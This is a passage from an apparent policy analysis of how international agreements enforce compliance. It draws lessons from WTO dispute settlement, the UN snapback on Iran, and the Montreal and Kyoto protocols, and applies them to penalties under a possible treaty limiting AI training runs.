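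| The panel reports | 12.8, 12.9 | Normally 6 months, at most 9 |
| Either side appeals on points of law | 17.5 | Normally 60 days, at most 90 |
| Members adopt the ruling | 16.4, 17.14 | Within 60 days, or 30 after an appeal |
| The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply | 21.3 | As a guideline, at most 15 months |
| If the two disagree on whether it has complied, a compliance panel decides | 21.5 | 90 days |
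| The winner may ask to retaliate | 22.2 | From 20 days after the reasonable period ends |
| Arbitrators settle the amount if the loser objects to it | 22.6, 22.7 | Within 60 days after the period ends |
| Members authorise retaliation | 22.6, 22.7 | Within 30 days after the period ends, or after the arbitration |

Four of these decisions use reverse consensus: setting up the panel, adopting its report, adopting the appeal ruling and authorising retaliation. At each one, a country can protect its case by attending the meeting and objecting to any attempt to stop it.

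Retaliation is still optional. Under Article 22.2 the winner "may" request it, and under Article 3.7 it is the last resort. Only governments that brought the complaint can ask, so without a complaint there is no retaliation, however clear the breach. A winner with permission can still choose not to retaliate, out of friendship, fear or concern for its own importers. The 1994 rules moved the decision from the membership as a whole to the injured state.

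The loser also has plenty of time before retaliation begins. Consultations (2 months), a panel and appeal (12), the reasonable period (15) and arbitration (2) add up to 31 months if everybody keeps to the limits. Retaliation must equal the harm the breach is doing, and it covers only harm from then on. If a measure costs a trading partner $100 million a year, the partner loses about $258 million before it can respond, and recovers none of it. A government can break the rules for two and a half years, repeal the measure just before the penalty begins, and face no penalty. Members have mostly accepted this in trade, where the aim is to get a tariff removed. The same timetable would be far too slow to stop an AI training run that takes five weeks.

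The rules also set conflicting deadlines by mistake. A compliance panel has 90 days to decide whether the loser has complied, but members are supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period. This came up in the dispute over bananas, when the United States asked to retaliate before a panel had ruled on Europe's revised rules. The arbitrators judged compliance themselves. Since then the two sides in a dispute have usually signed an agreement on which step comes first.

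### What winners did with their permission

| Dispute | Amount allowed per year | Used? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas: United States against the EU, 1999 | $191.4 million | Yes | The EU agreed to change its rules in April 2001 |
| Bananas: Ecuador against the EU, 2000 | $201.6 million | No | Ecuador reached its own agreement with the EU the same month |
| Gambling: Antigua and Barbuda against the United States, 2007 | $21 million | No | The United States kept its restrictions |
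| Airbus: United States against the EU, 2019 | About $7.5 billion | Yes | A truce in 2021 |

The EU's banana rules favoured fruit from former European colonies over Latin American fruit, much of which American companies sold. The United States retaliated with duties of 100 per cent on European goods such as handbags and bed linen. The two sides took two more years to reach a settlement, which let the EU phase in its new system by 2006. More litigation followed, and the parties made a final agreement in December 2009, over ten years after the first retaliation.

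Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, won the right to impose slightly larger penalties than the United States but had a harder time using them. It bought too little from Europe for higher tariffs to hurt European exporters, and the tariffs would have made machinery and other supplies more expensive for its own firms. The arbitrators accepted this and let Ecuador suspend some of its obligations to protect European copyrights, designs and place names, and to open its services market. Ecuador never did so. The threat may have helped it in the negotiations, but the United States was pressing the EU at the same time, so the threat's separate effect is hard to judge.

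Antigua had built an online betting industry, and American law shut it out of the US market. Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed $21 million, less than the US economy produced in a minute in 2007. Like Ecuador, Antigua could collect this amount by ignoring intellectual property rights, for instance by letting people sell copies of American films or software. In 2013 it got formal permission and announced plans to do this. The US government warned that "piracy" would hurt the chances of a settlement and discourage foreign investors, and Antigua did not go ahead.

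These awards are small because retaliation equals the winner's own losses, and a small economy's losses are small next to the offender's economy. A country that raises tariffs also hurts its own importers. A small country often depends on the offender for tourists, investment or aid, so it has to consider how the offender might respond. Although WTO law treats Antigua and the United States identically, the United States loses far less from a breach when Antigua is the victim.

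Retaliation has had more effect between large economies. The American case against European subsidies to Airbus took 15 years to reach the penalty stage. In October 2019 the United States imposed tariffs on European aircraft, wine, cheese and other goods. A year later the EU got permission for retaliation worth about $4 billion a year over US support for Boeing, and used it. By then Airbus had agreed to pay more for its loans from France and Spain. In June 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years without settling the underlying dispute.

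The best result came from an EU case against a tax break for American exporters. In 2002 the EU received permission for about $4 billion in retaliation. It waited until March 2004, then imposed a duty that began at 5 per cent and rose by one point a month. Congress repealed the tax break that October. The rising duty gave American exporters of unrelated goods a reason to lobby Congress, and the EU could afford to apply it.

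### Appealing into the void

The 1994 rules kept ordinary consensus for appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. The Dispute Settlement Body makes these appointments under Articles 2.4 and 17.2, and because it needs consensus, one government can block them. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom sit on each case. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear a case, and that member's term ended the next year.

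Under Article 16.4, WTO members may not adopt a panel report until any appeal is complete. A government that loses can therefore hold up the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Without an adopted ruling, there can be no reasonable period for compliance and no retaliation. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and it gives the loser back the veto it had under GATT.

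In September 2020 a panel ruled that US tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States immediately appealed into the void, and the Trump and Biden administrations both kept the tariffs in place, according to Do, in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*. Other countries have done the same, including Indonesia, which appealed in 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on nickel ore exports. By September 2026 there had been 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

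American officials say they are responding to real faults in the Appellate Body, which they accuse of creating obligations that governments never agreed to, treating its past rulings as binding precedent, and missing its 90-day deadline. In October 2026 they listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The United States also has an interest in the outcome, because many of the rulings limited the measures it uses to protect its own industries.

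Even so, the complaint points to a weakness in reverse consensus. In 1988, when GATT members were debating reform, the European Economic Community conceded that it seemed illogical for a government to be judge and jury in its own case, but thought it equally illogical to deny a government the right to block a panel's interpretation of the law. The 1994 rules removed that right and left governments almost no way to correct a ruling they thought wrong. Members can adopt an official interpretation of a WTO agreement, but in practice they do so by consensus, which the winner of the case can prevent. With no practical lawful way to overturn rulings, a government with enough power disabled the body that made them.

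Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under Article 25 of the 1994 rules, which lets governments agree to arbitration. Participants promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators and not to appeal into the void. The arrangement had 61 participants by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The Director-General argues that the promise matters more than the number of appeals, because it makes participants less likely to obstruct a ruling. The United States, the strongest member, has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover complaints against it. The EU went further in 2021 and gave itself the legal power to retaliate against countries that appeal into the void.

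Members still brought 22 new cases in the two years to March 2026. In that time, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. So losing governments often don't use an appeal to block a ruling, much as they often let reports through under GATT. We can't tell from these figures whether they would hold back when a ruling threatened something they cared about.

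The Dispute Settlement Body's meeting of 24 November 2026 showed which parts of the system still work. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, both imposed under Section 301. The United States objected, but that only delays the case, because the panel goes ahead at the second request unless Brazil itself joins a consensus against it. The United States also can't block the panel by refusing to agree on panelists, because after 20 days either party can ask the Director-General to appoint them. But if Brazil wins, the United States can stop the case by appealing.

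At the same meeting, China and Türkiye asked for more time before members considered a July report on Türkiye's measures on Chinese electric vehicles. The members agreed, since the deadlines matter only if one of the parties insists on them. Colombia then proposed, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States blocked the proposal, which was the 102nd attempt.

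Reform talks have produced no decision. In October, a two-day meeting of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, ended without one, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Members have discussed making panel reports final. This would remove appeals, the only step at which a losing member can now stop the process, but nobody could then correct a panel's mistakes.

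### How the Iran snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU. In return, the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore them that Russia and China could not veto. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which included the procedure known as snapback:

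1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on it within the 30 days.
4. If it has not adopted such a resolution by the end of that time, the old sanctions apply again as they did before 2015.

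The vote is on keeping the sanctions lifted, so a veto brings them back. If 14 members voted to keep them lifted and only Britain objected, Britain's veto would restore them. A Russian veto would do the same, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. To keep the sanctions lifted, Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France, whereas new sanctions would have needed nine votes and no veto from Russia or China.

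Russia and China accepted the snapback before they knew when anyone would use it. Goldschmidt had proposed something similar for all states that break nuclear safeguards. But Resolution 2231 covered only Iran, and it was due to end after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

Unlike the WTO process, the snapback procedure required no prior ruling. A notifying state needed only to believe that Iran had broken the deal, and no inspector, panel or court had to agree. In effect, three governments could each restore sanctions alone. The only penalty available was sanctions on Iran. When the United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, Iran could have complained to the Council, but the procedure offered no way to penalize the United States.

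### The attempt that failed and the one that succeeded

In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback. In a legal argument circulated by the United Nations (2020), it said that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right that it could not lose by leaving a non-binding political arrangement. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disputed this. Indonesia, which held the presidency, said there was no consensus and took no further action, so no draft came to a vote. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned. Almost no other government acted on the announcement, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

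Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions automatic, but the process still depended on Security Council members accepting that the complainant was entitled to complain, and on the Council's president putting a draft to the vote. The American reading was not absurd, but most governments thought that a state should not enforce a bargain it had abandoned. Without their support, the American claim to have restored sanctions had no practical effect.

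Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, from 2021. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, but they held back from using their power in the hope of a new agreement. They would lose that power after 18 October 2025, which forced them to choose. On 28 August, two months after the Israeli and American attacks that followed the IAEA Board's finding, they notified the Security Council.

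| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Postpone the deadline by six months | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on Iran (no veto applies) | 11–2–2 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the panel of sanctions experts | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

In September 2025, supporters of keeping UN sanctions on Iran lifted had only four Security Council votes, five short of the nine they needed, so Western governments did not have to rely on a veto. The sanctions returned because the snapback restored them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China would have vetoed a new proposal to impose the same sanctions, even if it had nine or more votes.

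Russia and China's draft resolution would have postponed the return of sanctions by six months, to 18 April 2026, and welcomed a new agreement between Iran and the IAEA, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Iran had made that agreement during the countdown to the sanctions' return, and abandoned it after they came back on 27 September, much as it had ended the wider inspections in 2006. The postponement might have given diplomacy more time, but it would also have let Iran gain time by making a promise it could later withdraw.

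### Sanctions that some governments do not recognise

Russia and China say the snapback never took place. They argue that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the deal, and Russia adds that the Europeans forfeited their right by breaking their own commitments. In their view, Resolution 2231 and the sanctions ended on schedule in October 2025. Iran's foreign ministry calls the European procedure an abuse of process. The Western governments reply that they followed the steps in the resolution and that the sanctions bind every UN member.

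The European case has a stronger basis in the text than the American one did in 2020, because the three states had not left the deal, and most of the Council has treated the sanctions as in force. But the argument that the three states failed to keep their own commitments is serious. Iran received little of the trade it had expected after 2018, and many lawyers hold that a party cannot enforce a bargain it is not keeping. No court has ruled on the question, and Resolution 2231 does not designate anyone to decide it.

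The sanctions ban trade in arms and missile technology and freeze assets. The EU and Britain restored their own measures within days, and the EU again banned imports of Iranian oil. Russia and China, whose cooperation would matter most, say the sanctions do not exist and can decline to enforce them. At the Council in September 2026, Britain accused Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine.

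The UN bodies that would monitor how widely states apply the sanctions are not working, so it is hard to measure. The snapback revived a committee of the Council's 15 members to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. But the committee needs a chair, whom Council members choose by agreement. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the committee still had no chair in September 2026 and could do no work. In April the UN Secretariat had proposed eight experts for the panel, and Russia and China rejected them all.

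On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after its finding of non-compliance. A day later, Western governments tried to revive the UN Iran sanctions committee, which Russia and China also opposed (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The panel's mandate was due to lapse on 26 September, and renewing it required an ordinary vote. On 17 September the renewal got 11 of 15 votes, but two vetoes defeated it. The panel had formally existed for a year and never had a member.

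France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. According to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), one possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one governments set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but its members would be France, Germany, Britain and the United States, all parties to the dispute, so Russia and China could easily dismiss its reports.

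The sanctions have not restored inspections. IAEA inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025, when Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. A war in Iran, which had lasted more than six months by September 2026, makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

### Where the resistance went

The WTO and Iran snapback procedures both worked as their drafters intended when the decisions were made. Since 1995, no losing government has blocked the adoption of a WTO ruling except by appealing to a court with no judges, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions on Iran from returning. Governments that objected then turned to decisions that still needed consensus or an ordinary vote, and appointments were the easiest to block.

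The vacancies had different consequences because they came at different stages of enforcement. The Appellate Body rules before a penalty is authorized, so while it has no members, any losing country can stop the penalty by appealing, and a small country can take advantage of the US block on appointments. The Iran sanctions committee and expert panel monitor sanctions already in effect. Without them, the sanctions formally remain in place and willing governments apply them, but nobody with UN authority records which governments do not.

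Some penalties also depend more than others on recognition by third countries. A country that wins a WTO case can raise its own tariffs whether or not third countries agree with the ruling. Sanctions on Iran work only if its main trading partners join in. A ban on supplying AI chips would fall somewhere between the two, because a few countries control most of the production, but a large country outside the ban could still resell the chips it had.

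If the United States and China were the only council members in an AI agreement, a reversed default would let the accuser impose a penalty alone, as would excluding the accused from the vote. The WTO avoids this by first requiring a ruling from three people who are not citizens of either party, and an official appoints them if the parties cannot agree. A similar appointment clause for the Appellate Body, or one that kept its members in office until they were replaced, would have made the American blockade much harder, but it would not have addressed the American objection to the rulings. A government that could neither correct the judges nor block their appointment might have left the WTO or openly ignored their rulings.

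## Choosing the penalty: the Montreal and Kyoto protocols

Reversing the default makes a penalty hard to stop, but drafters still have to choose the penalty. WTO retaliation raises prices in the country that imposes it, and Ecuador and Antigua never used their right to retaliate. Sanctions on Iran depend on cooperation from governments that do not recognise them. Two environmental treaties took other approaches. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members decide how to respond to a violation, and they mostly offer help. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, fixed its penalty in advance.

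### How the Montreal procedure works

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each ozone-depleting chemical a country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. A 2016 amendment adopted in Kigali extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not harm ozone but warm the climate. Every party reports its figures each year to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's staff.

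The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* sets out the non-compliance procedure. A case can start in three ways:

1. Another party refers a state and supplies supporting information.
2. The Secretariat notices a possible breach while preparing its annual report. It asks the state to explain, normally within three months, and must report the matter if that does not resolve it.
3. A state refers itself because it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

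The case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which the members elect from all regions for two-year terms. Its task is to find "an amicable solution". A party involved in a case may not help write or adopt the Committee's recommendation on it. In July 2026 the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room when the Committee reached a group of cases that included their own countries. This recusal rule does not exclude states friendly to the accused party or apply to the Meeting of the Parties, where all 198 members make the final decision.

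The Meeting "may" then call for steps to bring about compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three kinds: assistance (item A), cautions (item B), and suspension of specific rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding (item C). The list is only indicative, so it does not tie any breach to a particular item.

Like the WTO's appeal body, the Committee can lose members when governments disagree over appointments. Half of its seats stayed empty until July 2026 because two Eastern European and Central Asian states wanted the same seat. The parties called an extraordinary meeting to settle the dispute, and Uzbekistan gave way to Azerbaijan. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a vote would have been the first failure to reach consensus in the treaty's 40 years.

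### Mechanical findings, chosen responses

Finding a breach mostly means subtracting a party's limit from its reported production or consumption. In late 2025 the Secretariat identified 16 parties that were over the limit for reasons other than an allowed use, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). It did not consider intent at this stage.

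The table shows six cases from the Committee's meeting that autumn and the responses it chose or recommended, as recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decisions adopted by the Implementation Committee* (2025). Figures for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of refrigerants, are in tonnes weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone, and those for HFCs are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

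| Party | Chemical and year | Reported consumption | Limit | Excess | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | HFCs, 2024 | 1,773,126 | 399,935 | 343% | Aid continues; asked for better data or a plan |
| Israel | HCFCs, 2024 | 4.33 | 1.60 | 171% | Asked for a plan |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | HFCs, 2024 | 45,975 | 25,280 | 82% | Aid continues; caution |
| Zambia | HFCs, 2024 | 857,857 | 699,513 | 23% | Aid continues; caution |
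| Tajikistan | HFCs, 2023 | 457,613 | 424,270 | 8% | Aid continues; caution |
| North Korea | HCFCs, 2024 | 51.43 | 50.7 | 1% | Suspension of HCFC trade |

The smallest excess brought the heaviest response. Most of the differences in response have reasons that inspectors could check, so they do not necessarily show favouritism. Mali said that its baseline, the past consumption from which its limit is calculated, was wrong. North Korea had exceeded the limits in its own recovery plan in three different years and had not sent the revised plan that the Committee repeatedly requested.

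Israel's case is harder to judge. In November 2023, during the war, its government issued an emergency order lifting import limits on HCFCs for defence and medical cooling. The breach was deliberate, although Israel told the Committee that it had no workable alternative. Israel gave up little by reporting itself in September 2025, because its annual figures would have shown the excess anyway. Its consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025, well under the limit. In July 2026 the Committee sent a draft decision on Israel to the next Meeting of the Parties. Under a fixed penalty, Israel would have faced the same punishment as for any other excess, unless the treaty had an escape clause for emergencies.

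The parties declared Zambia in breach in November 2025, but the following March it showed that it had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately. The corrected figures put it within its limit. By July 2026, six countries, including Zambia, had established their compliance for 2024 by correcting their figures, and two more had done so by revising their baselines. An automatic penalty based on the first reported figures would have applied to all eight.

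Self-reported figures can also hide a breach. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a gap between the emissions of the gas HFC-23 that countries report and the amount that scientists estimate from the atmosphere. The treaty's fund has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring. Chip declarations would have the same weakness if inspectors only compared declared numbers with each other.

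### The first suspension

North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and agreed to a plan for returning to compliance by 2023. In 2021 it exceeded the plan's consumption target by 0.03 tonnes, and its representatives attributed this to a calculation error. In 2023 it should have stopped production but made 24.77 tonnes, and it consumed 57.76 tonnes against a target of 33.20.

The parties warned North Korea in three decisions that they might cut off its HCFC supply, and in November 2025 they did. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* suspends all HCFC trade between North Korea and other parties. The suspension ends when the Committee finds from reported data that the country has returned to compliance, or when the Meeting of the Parties decides otherwise. The parties can therefore lift the suspension by political decision even if the country has not met the technical test.

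This was the first use of item C, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), and the other parties gave up almost no trade as a result. None had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, although a few reported small imports from it in 2025. Yet North Korea's own figures for 2024 show consumption about 30 tonnes above production, which implies net imports of that amount. Either the figures are wrong or somebody shipped HCFCs without reporting it, and a ban on lawful trade does little to stop unreported shipments.

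North Korea called the suspension "wholly unacceptable" and said it cannot comply because UN sanctions block the technical and financial aid that the treaty promises to developing countries. The Secretariat replied that it has no power over the sanctions, and in July 2026 the Committee asked the Secretariat to look into an online workshop and a new plan. Aid had been the parties' main source of influence, and once the sanctions stopped it, they had no aid left to withhold. The case is also weak evidence of how they would treat a major producer such as China, which makes most of the world's HCFCs.

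### Money and the ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to switch to other chemicals, which lowers their cost of complying and gives them something to lose if they breach the treaty. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) examines the Committee's first years, when its main problem was countries that did not report their data. The Committee invited 16 persistent offenders to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. The parties threatened to cut off money from the Fund only once, against Mauritania, and got results almost immediately.

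Victor credits the Committee with some of the improvement in reporting but considers the Fund more important for developing countries. In the treaty's early years only about half of the parties fully met the reporting requirement, whereas 197 of 198 had reported their 2024 data by July 2026. Withholding aid is also easy for donors, because it saves them money, but it cannot be used against countries that receive none, such as Israel and the United States.

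At their most recent meeting, in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks. If the estimate is right, some developing countries will find it harder to comply, and the parties will have less money to withhold from those that do not.

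The Montreal Protocol's strictest penalty falls on states outside it. Article 4 requires every party to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, and the parties don't need to vote to apply the ban to a particular country. A non-party can get an exemption by submitting data that show it meets the limits, and Victor describes the Committee checking such data.

The ban on trade with non-parties became more effective as the treaty grew. If only ten countries had joined, they would have lost many customers under the ban, and outsiders would still have had plenty of other suppliers. Now that nearly every country has joined, members lose hardly any trade and an outsider has almost nobody to buy from. A party that withdrew would face the same ban. All 198 possible members have joined the original treaty, and the Secretariat found no trade with non-parties in 2024 or 2025. The ban probably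 encouraged countries to join, but the Fund also gave developing countries a reason to, and we cannot separate the two effects. Twenty-two parties have yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment, which covers HFCs, and its trade ban starts only in 2033.

The parties combined money and trade limits when Russia could not comply on time. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they would miss the deadline for ending production and use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, agreed to pay for the expensive projects that Russia, Belarus and Ukraine needed to comply, but only after the Committee had approved each country's plan. The parties also confined most of Russia's exports of these chemicals to other former Soviet states, so that it could not sell its excess production around the world. Russian factories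 stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important of the chemicals, in 2000, after foreign donors had paid for the closures. Again, both measures applied together, so the case does not show which one worked.

According to Victor, the Committee has no stronger powers because some governments doubted that they could meet the treaty's strict limits and were reluctant to accept a tougher procedure. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that deep commitments tempt states to cheat and make them wary of enforcement. Yet the treaty has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances with a mild procedure, along with a trade ban that applied by rule and a fund that made compliance affordable.

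### Kyoto's fixed penalty

The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrialised countries an allowance for their total emissions from 2008 to 2012. Countries could trade parts of their allowances, so a country that emitted less than its allowance could sell the difference. Teams of experts reviewed each country's reports and passed problems to an enforcement branch of ten people, who served as individuals, not government representatives. A decision needed three quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries.

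If a country still had excess emissions after a final period for buying credits, the branch had to apply three consequences:

1. The country lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.
2. It had to submit a plan for returning to compliance.
3. It could no longer sell emission allowances.

A country 100 million tonnes over its limit would therefore start the next period owing 130 million. The extra 30 per cent works like interest on a loan, at about 5.4 per cent a year over a five-year period. It was meant to make delaying cuts cost more than making them on time.

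The penalty rose with the size of the breach, and other countries did not have to give up any trade to impose it. But its legal basis was weak. *Compliance Committees and Recent Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2005) quotes Article 18, which requires an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted the procedure as an ordinary decision and never passed the amendment.

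The branch took up cases against eight countries during the first period. All concerned reporting, record-keeping or the calculation of an allowance rather than excess emissions. Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania temporarily lost access to emissions trading. Greece lost it in April 2008 because its system for estimating emissions was inadequate, and regained it that November after fixing the system. Ukraine's suspension lasted about five months. Croatia, which disputed how its allowance should be calculated under the treaty, was suspended for more than two years.

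These suspensions are the best evidence that such a penalty can work. Several of the countries had spare allowances to sell because their heavy industry had collapsed after communism, so suspension threatened their income. They could end it by fixing a specific fault, and reviewers could check the fix. However, repairing a reporting system is much easier than cutting a country's emissions.

### Why Canada never paid

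Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. He said that meeting the target would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' credits. The treaty required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

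At that point nobody could have found Canada in breach of its target, because reviewers still had to check the final figures and the remaining countries had until November 2015 to buy credits. The branch's only case on Canada, in 2008, concerned the country's electronic register of allowances, and the branch dropped it once Canada had fixed the register. *Compliance Committees and Recent Multilateral Environmental Agreements* had described Canada as a strong supporter of compliance committees six years before Canada announced its withdrawal.

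The penalty probably wasn't Canada's only reason for leaving. Kent also objected that the treaty did not limit emissions from China or from the United States, which had never ratified it. But leaving did Canada less harm than any other option, since it lost some reputation and no trade.

Canada could have avoided most of the penalty even without leaving. The 1.3 tonnes came out of the next allowance, so a country without a target for the second period had no allowance to deduct them from. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the treaty but took no second target. A country that did accept one could have asked for a larger allowance to offset the deduction. The penalty therefore depended on the offender agreeing to further limits after the breach.

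### Four criteria for an automatic penalty

The Montreal and Kyoto cases, together with the earlier example of the ally and the rival, suggest four criteria.

**The penalty should be proportionate.** A penalty that is the same for every breach gives a state that has passed the limit by accident no reason to stop there. Kyoto's deduction grew with every extra tonne. Drafters should also set a margin below which no penalty applies, so that an excess as small as North Korea's 0.03 tonnes does not trigger one.

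**The penalty should do little harm to the states that impose it.** Even with an automatic trigger, governments that have to carry out a penalty themselves will avoid one that harms them more than it helps their reputation. Kyoto's deduction required only an entry in a register.

**The penalty should be reversible.** Zambia could clear its name with corrected data because nothing irreversible had happened. Greece got its trading rights back after seven months.

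**Leaving a treaty should not be an easy way to escape a penalty.** A state that can leave will compare the penalty with what it would lose by leaving and choose the smaller loss. Suppose the penalty is 15 and the state would lose 4 by leaving. It will then commit a breach worth 10, because it can leave and lose only 4, and raising the penalty to 30 makes no difference. If inspectors detect 70 per cent of breaches, the loss from leaving would have to exceed 14.3 (10 ÷ 0.7) to deter this breach. Montreal's ban on trade with non-parties increases the loss from leaving, and Kyoto had nothing similar.

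### Three penalties for an AI agreement

The table applies the criteria to three penalties that an AI agreement might use.

| Penalty | Proportionate? | Cheap to impose? | Reversible? | Hard to escape by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of access to chips | Yes, by number of chips or months | Not for chip exporters | Mostly | Yes, if outsiders get no chips either |
| Loss of votes | Only by length of time | Yes | Mostly | No |
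| Release of the other parties from their limits | Only if the release is partial | Not if they value the limits | No | Yes |

**Loss of access to chips** is the closest penalty to Montreal's trade ban. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, sellers that refused to supply 100,000 of them would lose around $3 billion in sales, so their governments would face pressure to make exceptions. The draft by Scher and colleagues already refuses sales to non-parties by default, so an offender could not avoid the ban by leaving the agreement. Sales can resume if the finding of a violation was wrong, but the buyer does not get back the lost months of computing.

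China, however, makes some of its own chips. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but it is hard to imagine those governments cutting off their main military ally because a treaty required it. Chips that a state already has would also keep running. The ban would therefore be a weak threat to China and the United States, the two parties that matter most, though a serious one to most others.

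**Loss of votes** is easy to impose, and the OPCW used it against Syria. It has little effect on a large council, and a state that leaves the treaty gives up its vote anyway. On a council of two, such as the draft's Executive Council, it could be far too severe. If China lost its vote, the United States could decide alone on inspections and on changes to the training ceiling. A false finding could then do lasting harm, because decisions made during the suspension might stay in force after China got its vote back. Drafters could limit this harm by suspending only the offender's vote on its own case and freezing other major decisions, but the penalty would then be very mild.

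**Release of the other parties from their limits** is the only one of the three penalties that clearly threatens both Washington and Beijing. If one trains a forbidden model, the other is allowed to do the same. Leaving the treaty does not help the offender, because its rival is still free to respond. The release also does not require any third country to give up sales.

As a penalty, a return to racing has two serious faults. It punishes everybody who wanted the limits, and in Gan's model it leaves the state that complied as badly off as the cheater. It also cannot be undone. If inspectors later withdraw their finding, the models that other parties trained in the meantime still exist.

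A partial release from the limit would be less dangerous. If a state trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling, the treaty could let every other party carry out one monitored run of the same size and then return to the limit. This would be proportionate and might remove much of the cheater's advantage. But several powerful models would then exist instead of one, and if the finding was a false alarm, the release would have led to all of them. Release is therefore a poor response to a first finding, and even after a second test confirms the breach, it should let other parties exceed the limit by no more than the violator did.

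A deposit would avoid some of these problems. Each party could place money with a neutral institution when it joins, lose part of it in proportion to any breach, and get that part back if the finding proved wrong. To stop a state from leaving as Canada did, the institution would keep the deposit until inspectors had settled every case that began before the withdrawal. But the deposit would have to be worth more to a state than the breach, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from a secret model might accept losing any sum it had been willing to deposit.

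## Writing escape clauses and exits

The harder a penalty is to block or escape, the more a government worries that it may someday have a good reason to break the limit. An escape clause addresses this worry by letting the government do so lawfully if it meets certain conditions or gives something up in return. The government seeking relief decides whether to use an escape clause, whereas the enforcers decide whether to grant a waiver.

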